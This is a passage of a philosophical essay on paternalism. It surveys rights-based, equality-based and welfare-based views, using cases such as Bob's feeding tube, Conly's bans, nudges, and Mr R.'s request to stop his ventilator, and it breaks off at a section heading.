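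Interference can offend people even when it takes nothing that belongs to them. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warning that she may go deaf within a year unless she wears earplugs. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, and Rob hides his keys because he is worried about her hearing. The car and the keys are his, but many people would call this paternalistic, and Fatima could reasonably resent it.

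Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism consists in putting one's own judgement or agency in place of another person's. On her definition, which Groll quotes, this must concern the other person's interests or other matters properly under that person's control, and the paternalist must regard his own judgement or agency as superior, or likely to be. He need not be trying to benefit the other person. A colleague who rewrites your speech because he thinks he is the better writer acts paternalistically even if he is thinking only of the audience.

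*Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2024) sets out Jonathan Quong's argument that the insult in paternalism concerns equality. Paternalists treat a sane adult as though she were, at least for the moment, unable to pursue her own good rationally, which Quong thinks demeans her moral status as a free and equal citizen. Paternalists often see no such weakness in themselves, and then they also deny that she is their equal. Since the insult does not depend on any loss of freedom, Quong can object even to policies that only give people more options. He allows that a policy's benefits may be great enough to justify it anyway.

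Some interventions seem more insulting than others because of what they bypass. In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina wants to keep Ursula from enrolling at a college called Middling. She could make it harder for Ursula to enrol, make Middling look less attractive, or prevent Ursula from ever seriously considering it. According to the essay, Ursula has most reason to resent the last. That seems right, although she would still be free to do anything she wanted. The case is therefore a problem for the view, which Cholbi (2016) finds in some of Mill's remarks, that paternalists interfere with people's liberty to act as they desire.

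The insult is harder to identify when the surgeon's low opinion of Bob's judgement is accurate. Suppose Bob understands his options but is bad at weighing small risks against large benefits, and the surgeon has often seen him make this mistake. She has good evidence for her belief. It does not imply that Bob is stupid, because everyone makes errors of practical judgement, as Peter de Marneffe observes in a passage that Turner quotes. Even if people owe one another the benefit of the doubt, so that she needs more evidence than usual before thinking badly of his judgement, she may have enough.

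Turner argues that Quong confuses two kinds of status. Equal moral status entitles everyone to the same consideration however well or badly they choose, so noticing that someone chooses badly cannot reduce it. Turner thinks that if equality required people to pretend that everyone reasons equally well, they should reject that kind of equality. Social status consists in what other people think of someone. If a government gives poor families food vouchers because it does not trust them with cash, their neighbours may come to look down on them. Turner accepts that this is a harm, and he expects it to be greater in societies that are already very unequal. But it depends on attitudes that can change, so it is a reason to reform those attitudes rather than to think paternalism wrong in itself.

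Turner even thinks a state can act paternalistically with less offence than a friend can. Legislators who tax sugary drinks may be guarding against their own weaknesses as well as everyone else's, and the state has no willpower to compare with a citizen's, since it "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". This is convincing for general rules, but less so for rules the legislators will never have to follow, such as conditions attached to welfare payments. Turner grants that many politicians despise some of the people they govern, but he thinks this is a fault in them, not in paternalism.

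Midtgaard accepts that paternalism involves an insult, but he thinks the wrong lies in acting on a low opinion of someone and bypassing their agency, not in the opinion itself. He also thinks equality can be a reason to interfere. In his example, many women do not vote because they believe politics is for men, and legislators compel them to vote in order to strengthen their self-respect. Midtgaard concludes that the egalitarian reasons outweigh the insult. The example is less clear than he suggests, because overruling a woman's decision conflicts with the aim of persuading her that her judgement counts. But if he is right about any case of this kind, interference can sometimes be justified despite the insult.

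Fox (2019) denies that paternalism involves any special insult beyond an acute lack of the respect that people owe one another as persons. Stephen Darwall calls this recognition respect and distinguishes it from *appraisal respect*, which is esteem for someone's actual qualities. Sheintul (2026), in *False-Belief Paternalism*, argues that a paternalist's opinion of someone's agency matters if and only if it is falsely low. A paternalist with such an opinion fails to give the person the esteem she deserves, and by acting on it he makes it seem legitimate and prevents her from doing what was in fact prudent. If a widow manages her money well and her children take over her accounts, she has a grievance that a compulsive gambler would not have. But Sheintul does not claim that this explains why all paternalism is wrong, and it gives Bob no complaint against a surgeon who judges him accurately.

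Groll faced this difficulty in 2012. He imagined Eleanor, who bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose it. Few people would object if she had done it to save money. The ban also seems fine when Zella introduces it for her employees' good after they petition for it, even though she thinks she does not need their permission. Groll suggested that Eleanor acts wrongly because she distrusts the judgement of people who can judge well, but he admitted that it was "a hard question" why this should be wrong when the distrust is justified. By 2018 he had largely given up this explanation and appealed to a right instead.

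### Sovereignty over one's own life

Feinberg held that a person's life belongs to that person, and he compared this authority with a nation's authority over its territory. A nation may govern itself badly without giving its neighbours any right to invade. Similarly, Feinberg thought that the harm a competent person voluntarily does to himself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. On this view, a person's authority extends to his future, so young people who know that older smokers tend to regret having started may still choose to smoke, just as they may take on debts that their older selves will have to repay. Feinberg still allowed governments to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

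Groll's distinction between two ways of taking someone's will into account shows what respecting this right would require. Suppose Bob's surgeon considers everything that affects his good, including the distress of forced surgery and the value of running his own life, and concludes he is better off without the tube. She tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Groll thinks Bob would be upset, because the decision was never hers. She has treated his will as *substantially decisive*, meaning that it outweighed the other considerations about his good. She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, meaning that his refusal settles the matter and she should not weigh his good at all in deciding whether to operate.

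Groll compares a competent refusal to an order from someone with the authority to give it. Such an order can be a reason to act even if obeying it will do no good, whereas expert testimony gives nobody a reason to believe what she knows to be false. If Bob's refusal were only testimony about what is good for him, the surgeon could disregard it as soon as she had better evidence. Since it is more like an order, showing that it is bad for him does not cancel it. So a calculation that includes the value of choosing cannot capture his right, however high that value is. Bob's right to refuse surgery does not let him demand it, because a surgeon may have reasons to decline that have nothing to do with his good.

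Feinberg restricted personal sovereignty to decisions that do not directly involve other people's interests, but it is hard to find many such decisions. Bob's death, for example, would affect his whole family. In 2018 Groll avoided this problem by looking at why the other person acts instead of whom the decision affects. He proposed that competent people have an exclusive right to act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. On this view, Rob wrongs Fatima if he hides his keys for her sake, but not if he keeps them to save petrol.

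This seems to rule out presents. In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022), Amy gives her colleague Sam a book for his birthday because she thinks he will enjoy it. Groll would say that people normally have implicit permission to give presents. Sheintul doubts that Sam, a mere colleague, has given Amy any such permission, and without it she would owe him an apology, which is absurd. If Sam has said he does not want a book and Amy gives him one to get him reading, she does wrong him, but Sheintul thinks this is because she ignores a decision that was his to make.

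Sheintul is not sure that hard paternalism always violates a right. If it does, she thinks the right is one against others taking over decisions within one's own sphere, which would include health, education, religion and relationships. Her proposal handles presents better, but it again raises the problem of where the sphere ends. It also has trouble with Rob's case. He would interfere with Fatima's plans just as much if he kept the car at home to save petrol, so his reason for acting still seems to matter.

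### Control over one's own good

Jonathan Parry has a different account of what sovereignty protects. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), he argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies and property. In a 2024 talk on the theory, he said that when someone rejects a benefit, other people may not appeal to that benefit to justify their actions.

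A surgeon needs a justification for cutting into a patient's abdomen, normally the good that the operation will do the patient. Once Bob refuses the tube, she may no longer use this justification, even if she is certain that the tube would give him ten good years. Similarly, your neighbour cannot justify taking your car by showing that he would make better use of it. According to LSE's summary of the paper (2026), people also trespass when they try to benefit someone without adequately consulting her will. A surgeon who operated before telling Bob about the tube would therefore wrong him too.

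The theory may have consequences for third parties. Suppose a passer-by could save a man from a burning house only by smashing a neighbour's gate. Saving the man's life would ordinarily justify the damage. But if the man has competently refused rescue, it seems the passer-by cannot use the man's survival to justify breaking the gate.

According to Van Oosterum, Groll thinks the right excludes a person's good as a *motive* for acting, while Parry thinks the right excludes it as a *justification*. An advantage of Parry's theory is that a surgeon who operated on Bob only to practise her technique could not defend herself by pointing out how much he had benefited, even though she had no paternalistic motive. Rob's keys are a harder case for the theory, because people do not usually need to justify keeping their own keys.

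Parry's comparison with property is imperfect, since a person's good is not used up when someone else appeals to it. The theory also risks excluding too much. If Bob's refusal meant that the surgeon could not consider his good at all, she would have no reason to come back tomorrow with a clearer explanation, as a good doctor would. The theory is more plausible if his refusal only stops her from using his good to justify acts that need his permission. Van Oosterum, in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, rejects the whole strategy of excluding a person's well-being as a reason.

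### The case for hard paternalism

Arneson argues that no right against paternalism can be absolute. Every right protects some interest, but violating the right may damage that interest very little. Suppose a man is falling to his death from a tall building and someone shoots him for target practice. The shooter violates the man's right not to be shot, but shortens his life by only a couple of seconds. In a case of paternalism, the right always conflicts with the good of the person who has it, and the good at stake can be enormous even when the interference is slight. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right in such cases.

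Arneson also thinks Feinberg's comparison of people with nations supports a more extreme view than Feinberg's own. As a soft paternalist, Feinberg would let others interfere with choices that are not voluntary enough, and he requires more voluntariness when the danger is greater. But nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico because Mexico's government has based its policies on false theories. If people were sovereign in this way, they would have a right to act on their delusions too. Feinberg does not allow this, yet he protects disastrous choices as long as they are voluntary enough. Arneson doubts that voluntariness can matter so much, since luck can let people live very well without much careful deliberation, or bring them one disaster after another despite it.

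One of Arneson's test cases is a law that requires people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg would justify it partly by the burden on other people, such as taxpayers who pay for the hospitals and hunters who would have to live with having shot someone. He would also justify it as protection for walkers who have not thought about the risk. Arneson imagines that every walker knows the risk and has insurance, and that the hunters would feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible, which suggests that protecting the reckless walkers was a good reason for it all along.

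In a more extreme case, Tom, a young man, wants to end his life over a disappointment, such as someone else taking the rabbit he had hoped to adopt from a shelter. He is competent and knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles imply that nobody may forcibly stop him, and Arneson credits Feinberg with accepting such implications. But Arneson thinks that people hold their lives in trust and have a duty to make something worthwhile of them. This duty disappears when illness leaves little to live for, so it does not forbid a dying man to end his life to escape terrible pain.

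Arneson's last argument is about fairness. People who choose badly, often through no fault of their own, could gain a great deal from paternalistic laws, which do little for people who choose well. Since bad choosers tend to have worse lives already, he suspects that anti-paternalism is an ideology that serves good choosers at the expense of bad ones.

Kalle Grill raises four objections to the absolute view that a person's good can never justify interfering with her voluntary choices:

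- People must sometimes stand by while others kill or severely harm themselves, even when it would be easy to stop them.
- This is so even if those others are fully informed and rational and agree that there are good reasons to stop them for their own sake.
- The view does not explain why it is permissible to coerce a young teenager for her own good, though she is substantially autonomous, but not an adult.
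- Very similar acts can differ sharply in whether they are justified. If a man on his way to a damaged bridge knows slightly too little for his choice to count as voluntary, others may hold him back by force. If he has read one more line of the warning notice, they may not touch him.

Grill concludes that liberty can outweigh strong reasons to do with a person's good, but that it never makes those reasons invalid.

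These are good objections to an absolute right, but a right can be very strong without being absolute. Groll thinks hard paternalism is always wrong in one respect, which leaves open whether something else justifies it. Someone could hold Tom back, believe this was right, and still think he owes Tom an apology.

Arneson's other arguments are less persuasive. A duty not to waste one's life does not by itself give anyone else the authority to enforce it. His fairness argument assumes that the laws will be wise, but people who choose badly will probably have little influence on them. Laws aimed at these people may also lower their social status in the way Turner describes.

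A right to decide about one's own good could be strong enough to forbid forcing surgery on Bob even if it is not absolute. He would lose years of life without the tube, but forced surgery is a very serious intrusion, unlike having to wear a seatbelt or a red jacket.

### Contracts into slavery

Mill himself made an exception in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he says that a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave should be void. He argues that the reason not to interfere with a man's choices is to protect his liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all his future liberty. Mill thought that the principle of freedom could not require that anyone be "free not to be free".

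This exception is hard to limit to slavery. If Mill may cancel the contract because it would end the man's freedom, he seems to have a similar reason for operating on Bob, whose death would end his freedom more completely. Feinberg has the opposite problem. On his view, according to Arneson, people can give up almost any of their autonomy rights, even for the distant future. A sufficiently voluntary slavery contract would then seem valid. Nozick accepted that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

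The state can refuse to enforce a slavery contract without being paternalistic. A slave-owner needs courts and police to bring back a slave who runs away. If they refuse, the slave can still serve his master for as long as he likes. Shiffrin similarly argues that courts may decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts because they do not want to assist in exploitation. Groll agrees that refusing to take part in a practice on grounds of conscience is different from paternalism.

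A man who signs himself into slavery and later runs away is a competent person refusing to serve. If competent people have the right to decide about their own good at every point in their lives, his earlier signature cannot take that right away. But this makes it harder to explain why anyone may be held to an ordinary debt. Perhaps it is because a debtor owes only money and remains in charge of the rest of his life.

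### Partners and friends

People often think it is less objectionable to interfere with a partner than with a stranger. Munch and Midtgaard (2026), in *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, compare two cases. In one, Marc sees a stranger drinking heavily in a park and hides the stranger's bottle opener. In the other, he hides the bottle opener from his partner Sarah, who drinks too much. The benefit and the interference are about the same in both cases, so it is puzzling that hiding Sarah's opener seems less bad.

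Munch and Midtgaard explain the difference with Margaret Gilbert's idea of a *joint commitment*, which two people undertake as a unit. If Michael and Margaret agree to go for a walk together, he may demand that she wait for him, and she ought to help him if he stumbles. A stranger would have to ask before helping. Marc and Sarah are jointly committed to their relationship, so if her drinking threatens it, hiding the opener may be an appropriate way for him to act on that commitment. The commitment comes partly from Sarah's own will, which weakens her complaint that he is acting against her will. The complaint still has some force, because she would resist if she knew what he was doing.

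How much a partner may do depends on what the couple are committed to. If Sarah spends a short time on TikTok every day and this annoys Marc, their relationship probably does not permit him to stop her. A couple might even agree never to interfere paternalistically with each other's goals. If one of them were about to step onto a bridge without knowing it was damaged, a stranger could then justify stopping her more easily than her partner could.

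In earlier work, Bengtson and Midtgaard argued that paternalism is not less wrong in intimate relationships. They rejected several explanations of why it might be less wrong, including shared projects, vulnerability and partners' better knowledge of each other. Munch and Midtgaard agree that it is not always less wrong, but they think joint commitments explain why it sometimes is. Groll similarly thinks partners give each other loose permission to look after one another. He thinks students give their teachers a more limited permission, which is why a professor may insist on seeing drafts of their papers.

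These explanations work best when the permission is fairly specific. Sarah may be fully committed to Marc without having agreed to let him manage her drinking. Marc also has to judge for himself what their commitment allows, and he is not impartial, since he will benefit if she stops. Munch and Midtgaard accept that he can get this wrong, for example by advising her to wear something less revealing to a nightclub. English law treated marriage as a wife's standing consent to sex until the courts rejected the doctrine in 1991, which is a good reason to be wary of inferring particular permissions from a general commitment. Bob's wife may plead with him more persistently than a stranger could, but he did not consent to surgery by marrying her.

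### Imposing a definition and forming one

Bob's right to decide about his life gives him no authority over what other people think about it. The surgeon does not need his permission to conclude that the tube would be best for him. She can also reach that conclusion without having a low opinion of him, since two people can reason equally well and still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. His only possible complaint about her opinion itself is the one Sheintul describes, which applies only if she underrates his ability to run his life.

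It is less clear whether Bob's doctor may try to persuade him to accept the tube. Midtgaard does not think rational persuasion infringes autonomy, though he notes that George Tsai thinks it can sometimes be paternalistic. One honest conversation leaves the decision with Bob, but ten visits in a week may be an attempt to wear him down. If the right Groll describes covers persuasion, even the first visit needs Bob's permission, since she comes mainly for his good. Patients presumably give their doctors permission to advise them, but Bob can withdraw it by telling her not to raise the subject again.

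She can also impose her view on Bob without force, by lying about the risks or hiding the fact that he may refuse. Even leaving him alone can fail to respect his right, if she does so only because she judged that his wishes outweighed the case for operating. Bob would get what he wants today, but she would operate tomorrow if that judgment changed.

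## Correcting people's choices by their own standards

Bob might refuse the feeding tube even though he wants above all to go on living. His surgeon could then say that operating would serve his purposes, not hers. Many defenders of interference argue this way. They say they do not define anyone's good, because they take a person's ends as given and only stop the person from defeating them. This is true only if the standard they apply really is the person's own and someone else can find out what it requires.

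### Conly's case for bans

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People have fairly stable ends of their own, such as health and financial security.
2. Errors in reasoning often lead them to choose means that defeat these ends.
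3. Education and incentives do not correct enough of these errors.
4. Some bans would correct them, at a lower cost than the errors themselves.
5. The freedom to make such errors is not valuable enough to outweigh the benefit.
6. So governments should impose those bans.

Correcting people's choices by their own standards is meant to be weak paternalism, since it corrects only their means. It will often be hard paternalism too, because it interferes with informed choices. Many smokers, for example, know the risks and choose to smoke.

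The first premise matters to Conly because she rejects objectivism about well-being. She would like everyone to read *Middlemarch* but sees no justification for a compulsory reading hour. Critics point out that people's preferences often change with how their options are presented, which suggests that people have no stable ends to serve. Conly answers that presentation mostly affects their choice of means. For example, a clever description may persuade a man to take out a ruinous mortgage, but he won't be content to be homeless, however someone describes it.

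Conly supports the second premise with evidence of biased judgement and with an analogy. If the person next to you were about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and did not believe your warning, you would grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are essentially the same. But this man is mistaken about what is in the bottle, so even a soft paternalist would stop him, whereas smokers know what is in the packet. Conly says that motorcyclists who ride without helmets only "sort of know" the risk, because they do not vividly imagine life after an injury. That is surely true of some smokers too, but also of most people who drive, marry or have children.

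As evidence for the third premise, she notes that about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she was writing, despite decades of warnings and high taxes. Education has not stopped these people from smoking, but to conclude that it has failed to correct an error, we would have to know already that people who fully understood the risks would quit smoking.

Conly supports banning an unhealthy activity only if it conflicts with people's own long-term ends, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other policy would do better. New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants easily meets these conditions. The city first spent a year asking restaurants to stop using them, but the share using them stayed at half of those it could check. After the ban, fewer than 2 per cent used them. Trans fats raise the risk of heart disease, and hardly anyone can taste the difference when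 cooks replace them.

She is much more doubtful about the city's 2010 proposal to stop people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps, which help poor Americans buy groceries. The drinks are cheap enough to buy with cash, orange juice has more calories than cola, and people greatly enjoy cola. A rule that applied only to the poor might also suggest that they don't deserve small pleasures. She would leave alcohol legal. She also would not let officials choose anyone's spouse or career, because they don't know enough to choose well.

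The economist Edward Glaeser objects that people have a stronger incentive to get their own decisions right than legislators have to get them right for others. Conly replies that people also face stronger temptations than legislators do. Someone writing a shopping list at home leaves off the cupcakes she will buy once she can smell them, and legislators are like the person at home. This is a good reply where temptation is the problem, but a weaker one where the legislator cares less about cupcakes than the shopper does.

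Conly has since generalised the fifth premise. In *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?*, an interview Jacobin published in October 2026, she says that liberties are valuable only for their consequences, as toothpaste is valuable only because it protects teeth. If a liberty does more harm than good, she says, losing it "is no loss". According to her interviewer, she now supports restrictions that include limits on how much meat people eat and a ban on spreading dangerous falsehoods. These could also be defended as protecting other people or animals, so they need not be paternalistic.

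This view of liberty is hard to combine with Conly's view of well-being. If a person's good consists in achieving her own ends, and one of those ends is to run her own life, then taking a decision away from her sets back her good, whatever else it does. Conly counts people's resentment of being bossed about as a drawback, but someone can care about making her own decisions without feeling resentment, for instance because she never learns that an option has disappeared.

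### Accepting a risk

Conly's argument depends on distinguishing people's ends from their means, which is hard to do when a choice involves risk. Mill thought a passer-by may stop a man from crossing a bridge that is certain to collapse. But if the bridge is only dangerous, Mill thought that "no one but the person himself can judge" whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

Suppose a woman of 25 will live to 85 if she does not smoke and to 75 if she does. If each year without cigarettes is worth 1 to her and smoking adds *x* to the value of each year, her remaining life is worth 60 without cigarettes and 50(1 + *x*) with them. Smoking is then the better choice by her own standard if *x* is greater than 0.2.

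Suppose two such women both wrongly believe that smoking will cost them only two years. For the first, *x* is 0.1. She expects a life worth 63.8 if she smokes, but will get one worth only 55, so she is defeating her own ends. For the second, *x* is 0.3. Her life as a smoker will be worth 65, and she would go on smoking even if a doctor corrected her. Although both women want to be healthy and both smoke, a ban would help the first and harm the second.

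No medical textbook gives the value of *x*, because *x* measures how much the woman cares about one of her ends compared with another. It is part of what she wants, as the weights on achievement and closeness were for the young woman choosing between two lives. Knowing that someone values her health doesn't show that a ban would serve her ends, because almost nobody values health above everything else. Conly accepts that enjoyment is also a long-term goal, and that people reasonably ski although they might break their necks. So whoever designs the ban has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much risk. Trans fats are such a convincing example because *x* is close to zero for everybody.

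She could reply that most smokers probably wish they did not smoke, which suggests that *x* is low for most of them. This is decent evidence, and better than a legislator's opinion of smoking. It supports a ban if there are many more women like the first than like the second, or if the first kind lose much more by smoking than the second kind gain. That argument is defensible, but anyone who makes it has to accept that the ban will override some people's ends for the sake of other people's. A policy that let people bind themselves, such as requiring a licence to buy cigarettes and letting anyone give theirs up permanently, would avoid this problem but would help fewer smokers.

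### Nudges and the chooser's own judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism. They hope to correct people's mistakes while leaving them free to choose differently. People they call choice architects use defaults, reminders, warnings and labels to steer others towards better choices. Their aim, as Sugden quotes it, is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

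In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains this test with imaginary cases. Luke has heart disease and often forgets his medicine, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. Edna has been meaning to join her university's pension plan for years. The university starts enrolling everyone unless they opt out, and she is pleased. Ted wants to stop smoking but cannot, until horrible pictures on the packets put him off. All three wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards, so nobody has replaced their standards with someone else's.

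Sunstein compares such nudges to a satellite navigation device, which he calls paternalistic about means because it is supposed to know better than the driver how to get where she is going. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply with the same title, objects that if every car mechanic and road atlas is paternalistic, the word no longer means anything useful. He is right, because a driver who switches the device on has asked for its help and keeps her liberty, so the device fails two of Gerald Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. Edna's case is closer to paternalism because nobody asked her whether she wanted help.

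Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had "any issue" of self-control, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden replies that "any issue" is a very low bar, and that the question nudged people by first telling them that many others believe they have one. He would rather count the people who use devices to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, about 3,000 a week, or one in 900, used a button to lock themselves out of their accounts. That is too few to show that most gamblers want help, but whatever keeps people gambling may also keep many who want help from pressing the button.

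Conly thinks nudges combine the faults of the alternatives. They fail to respect people's rationality, because they exploit people's biases instead of reasoning with them, and they still leave people free to smoke, so many will. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch share the first worry. They think using flaws in someone's decision-making to influence her reduces her control over her own evaluations, even if every option remains open. This worry applies more to Edna's default than to Luke's messages, which only remind him of something he has already decided to do. But Edna loses fairly little autonomy, since she can opt out whenever she thinks about it.

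### Whether there are true preferences underneath

The test works less well for people whose preferences depend on the nudge. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug, and were asked what they would sell it for, valued it at $7.12. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungry, whatever time of day the snack was due. The apparent inconsistency in these choices does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high, or whether a healthy snack is better than an unhealthy one.

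Many economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They then measure her well-being by these *latent preferences*. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. But nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Even if that theory is correct, the slow system may have evolved to assist the fast one, and it need not have a complete set of preferences.

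They give the example of Joe, who takes cake if the cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit if the fruit is. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he knows everything relevant, never makes an error in reasoning and has perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better, all things considered. If so, he can take whichever one catches his eye without making a mistake. Then Joe has not made a mistake either, and the cafeteria manager cannot use SuperReasoner's choice to decide where to put the cake.

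Hausman, who defends purification, has replied that one can identify a mistake without believing in an inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that eating large amounts of sugar damages it, and regrets doing so every time, it is reasonable to conclude that she would act more rationally if she stopped. This seems right, and it fits Ted as well. Infante and colleagues also allow that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when a household pays more than it has to for the same electricity. But neither Hausman's example nor theirs helps with Joe, who has no regrets and does not pay more for the same thing. Always giving him cake would make his choices consistent, and so would always giving him fruit.

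Sunstein accepts that cases are difficult when a person's preference depends on the default. In one of his examples, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and does not want to switch. She would have felt the same about an expensive plan with better cover if her employer had enrolled her in that instead, so either default makes her better off as judged by herself. Sunstein says that this test still rules out defaults she would dislike. To choose between the remaining ones, he says, planners must look directly at her welfare or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

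Sugden doubts that the test achieves even this much. He discusses another patient from Sunstein's examples, Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Thomas is content with his decision until, shortly before the operation, he reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. Sunstein assumes that a nudge leaves people with a settled opinion, but if Thomas's opinion depends on what he has just read, his doctor cannot use it to decide what he ought to read.

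When Sunstein turns to Mary's welfare to choose her default, he needs a view of what is good for her that does not come from her. This may be harmless, since she loses nothing if neither plan is better for her. But whoever sets the default has still decided something on her behalf. Thaler and Sunstein say that this is unavoidable, because the cake must go somewhere on the counter. The manager cannot avoid influencing customers, but she need not be acting for their good. She could arrange the food at random, or put whatever will spoil soonest at the front. Her reason is paternalistic only if she puts the fruit at the front because she thinks customers should eat it.

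The same difficulty affects Conly's reply about stable ends. Wherever the cake is, Joe wants both to be healthy and to enjoy his lunch, but the arrangement of the counter changes how much weight he gives to each. A smoker's *x* may vary in the same way, depending on whether she has just seen a picture of a diseased lung or a film with a glamorous smoker.

### The fully informed self

SuperReasoner is an *idealised self*, a person as she would be with fuller information, imagination or coherence. Philosophers used idealised selves to define a person's good long before economists tried to purify preferences. In Peter Railton's definition, the best-known one, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her to want.

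Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all about his body, would want him to want water instead. The question is what Lonnie-Plus wants *for Lonnie*, because the two have different needs. A book about dehydration would help Lonnie but not Lonnie-Plus, who already knows everything in it.

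This works for the choice between water and milk, but choosing between whole lives is harder. The informed self would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Sobel (1994) presses this difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, which calls the full-information approach "unworkable", and Connie Rosati raised a similar one a year later. For example, a young man could spend his life as a farmer in a strict religious community and never seriously consider leaving. Nobody who has also lived as a film director in Los Angeles can know what that life is like, because part of the experience is not knowing the alternatives.

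If the informed self lives each life in turn and forgets it before starting the next, the problem of the farmer is solved. But at the end it has to remember all the lives and rank them, and it is not obvious whose values it should use. The farmer would rank them by piety and the director by excitement. A mind that suddenly remembered thousands of incompatible lives might also be unable to advise anyone. Even if it could cope, it might wish its former self dead, because it might see an ordinary life the way most people see life after a severe brain injury.

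Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed adviser may lack authority over the person advised. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning everything would change someone a great deal, and the resulting adviser might care about things that do not matter to the original person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also thinks the theory cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because it identifies people with their present motives, which may conflict with their ideals. For example, a bad-tempered man might want to be gentle, but an adviser who started from his present motives might tell him to find a job where shouting is useful. Beaulieu replies that the man's ideal of gentleness is itself one of his motives, so the adviser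 should take it into account. This is a reasonable answer for ideals he already has, but it does not show that he should defer to an adviser whose ideals he does not share.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's definition has a limit. My informed self cannot want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me to have, so what it can reasonably want me to want is limited by the information it could reliably convey to me. If Shemmer is right, the definition gives a paternalist much less support than she might have hoped, because a well-informed friend could usually just tell Lonnie anything his informed self could convey to him.

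These objections damage the full-information definition of the good more than they damage ordinary corrections. A woman who is allergic to nuts would not want the dish if she knew it contained them, and a friend can know this without imagining every life she might lead. The friend corrects one belief and leaves her values unchanged. The more an adviser has to change about a person to reach an answer, the weaker the claim that the answer is that person's own.

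### Mr R. and his former values

*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) tries to explain when a correction still counts as the person's own. *External* paternalists correct someone by a standard that is not hers, such as their society's values. In Ben-Moshe's example, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, because most people think the patient's beliefs are mistaken. *Internal* paternalists correct her by her own judgements, either as they are or as they would be under better conditions. These may be the judgements of her true self, meaning her deepest and most stable values, or of her ideal self, meaning the person she would be with more imagination or more coherent values.

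Mr R., a married man of 42 with three children, breaks his neck in a riding competition. He is paralysed from the neck down and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full decision-making capacity, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks for the ventilator to be disconnected. But two years earlier, when considering the possibility of such an accident, he had told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that trauma has distorted his judgement and that the doctors should refuse his request because he is not himself.

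Ben-Moshe thinks this would be easier to justify than the transfusion, since the intern appeals to what Mr R. has long valued. It would be easier still if Mr R. could come to recognise the authority of those values by thinking the matter through, rather than through a conversion that bypasses his reason. This also limits how long the doctors may resist his wish to die. If he talks about his situation over an extended period and still prefers to die, they should accept that this may be what he really wants. Ben-Moshe adds that doctors should act this way only if they or the family know the patient well, keep deliberating with him and are wary of imposing their own values.

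These are humane conditions, but the appeal to a true self supports them less than it seems to. If Mr R. had always said he would rather die than live paralysed, and after the accident he asked to live, nobody would disconnect the ventilator out of respect for his true self. The justification for waiting in the original case is more likely that death is irreversible, that he has had only a few days to think, and that most people with severe spinal injuries later say they are glad to be alive. A doctor can tell him all of this and ask him to wait. His earlier remark is also worth mentioning, but he made it before he was paralysed and may have been wrong about how he would feel.

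Ben-Moshe also suggests widening soft paternalism to cover such cases, arguing that people who act against their deepest values, or without deliberating, are not making choices that are fully their own. If a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to accept blood, it would be sensible to check whether the choice was really his, but that would not by itself justify overriding him. Soft paternalists have always been able to say that they leave competent, informed people alone, and Mr R. is both. If an uncharacteristic choice is enough to remove that protection, people lose it whenever they change their minds about something important, which is when they are most likely to need it.

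### Coercion in the name of a real self

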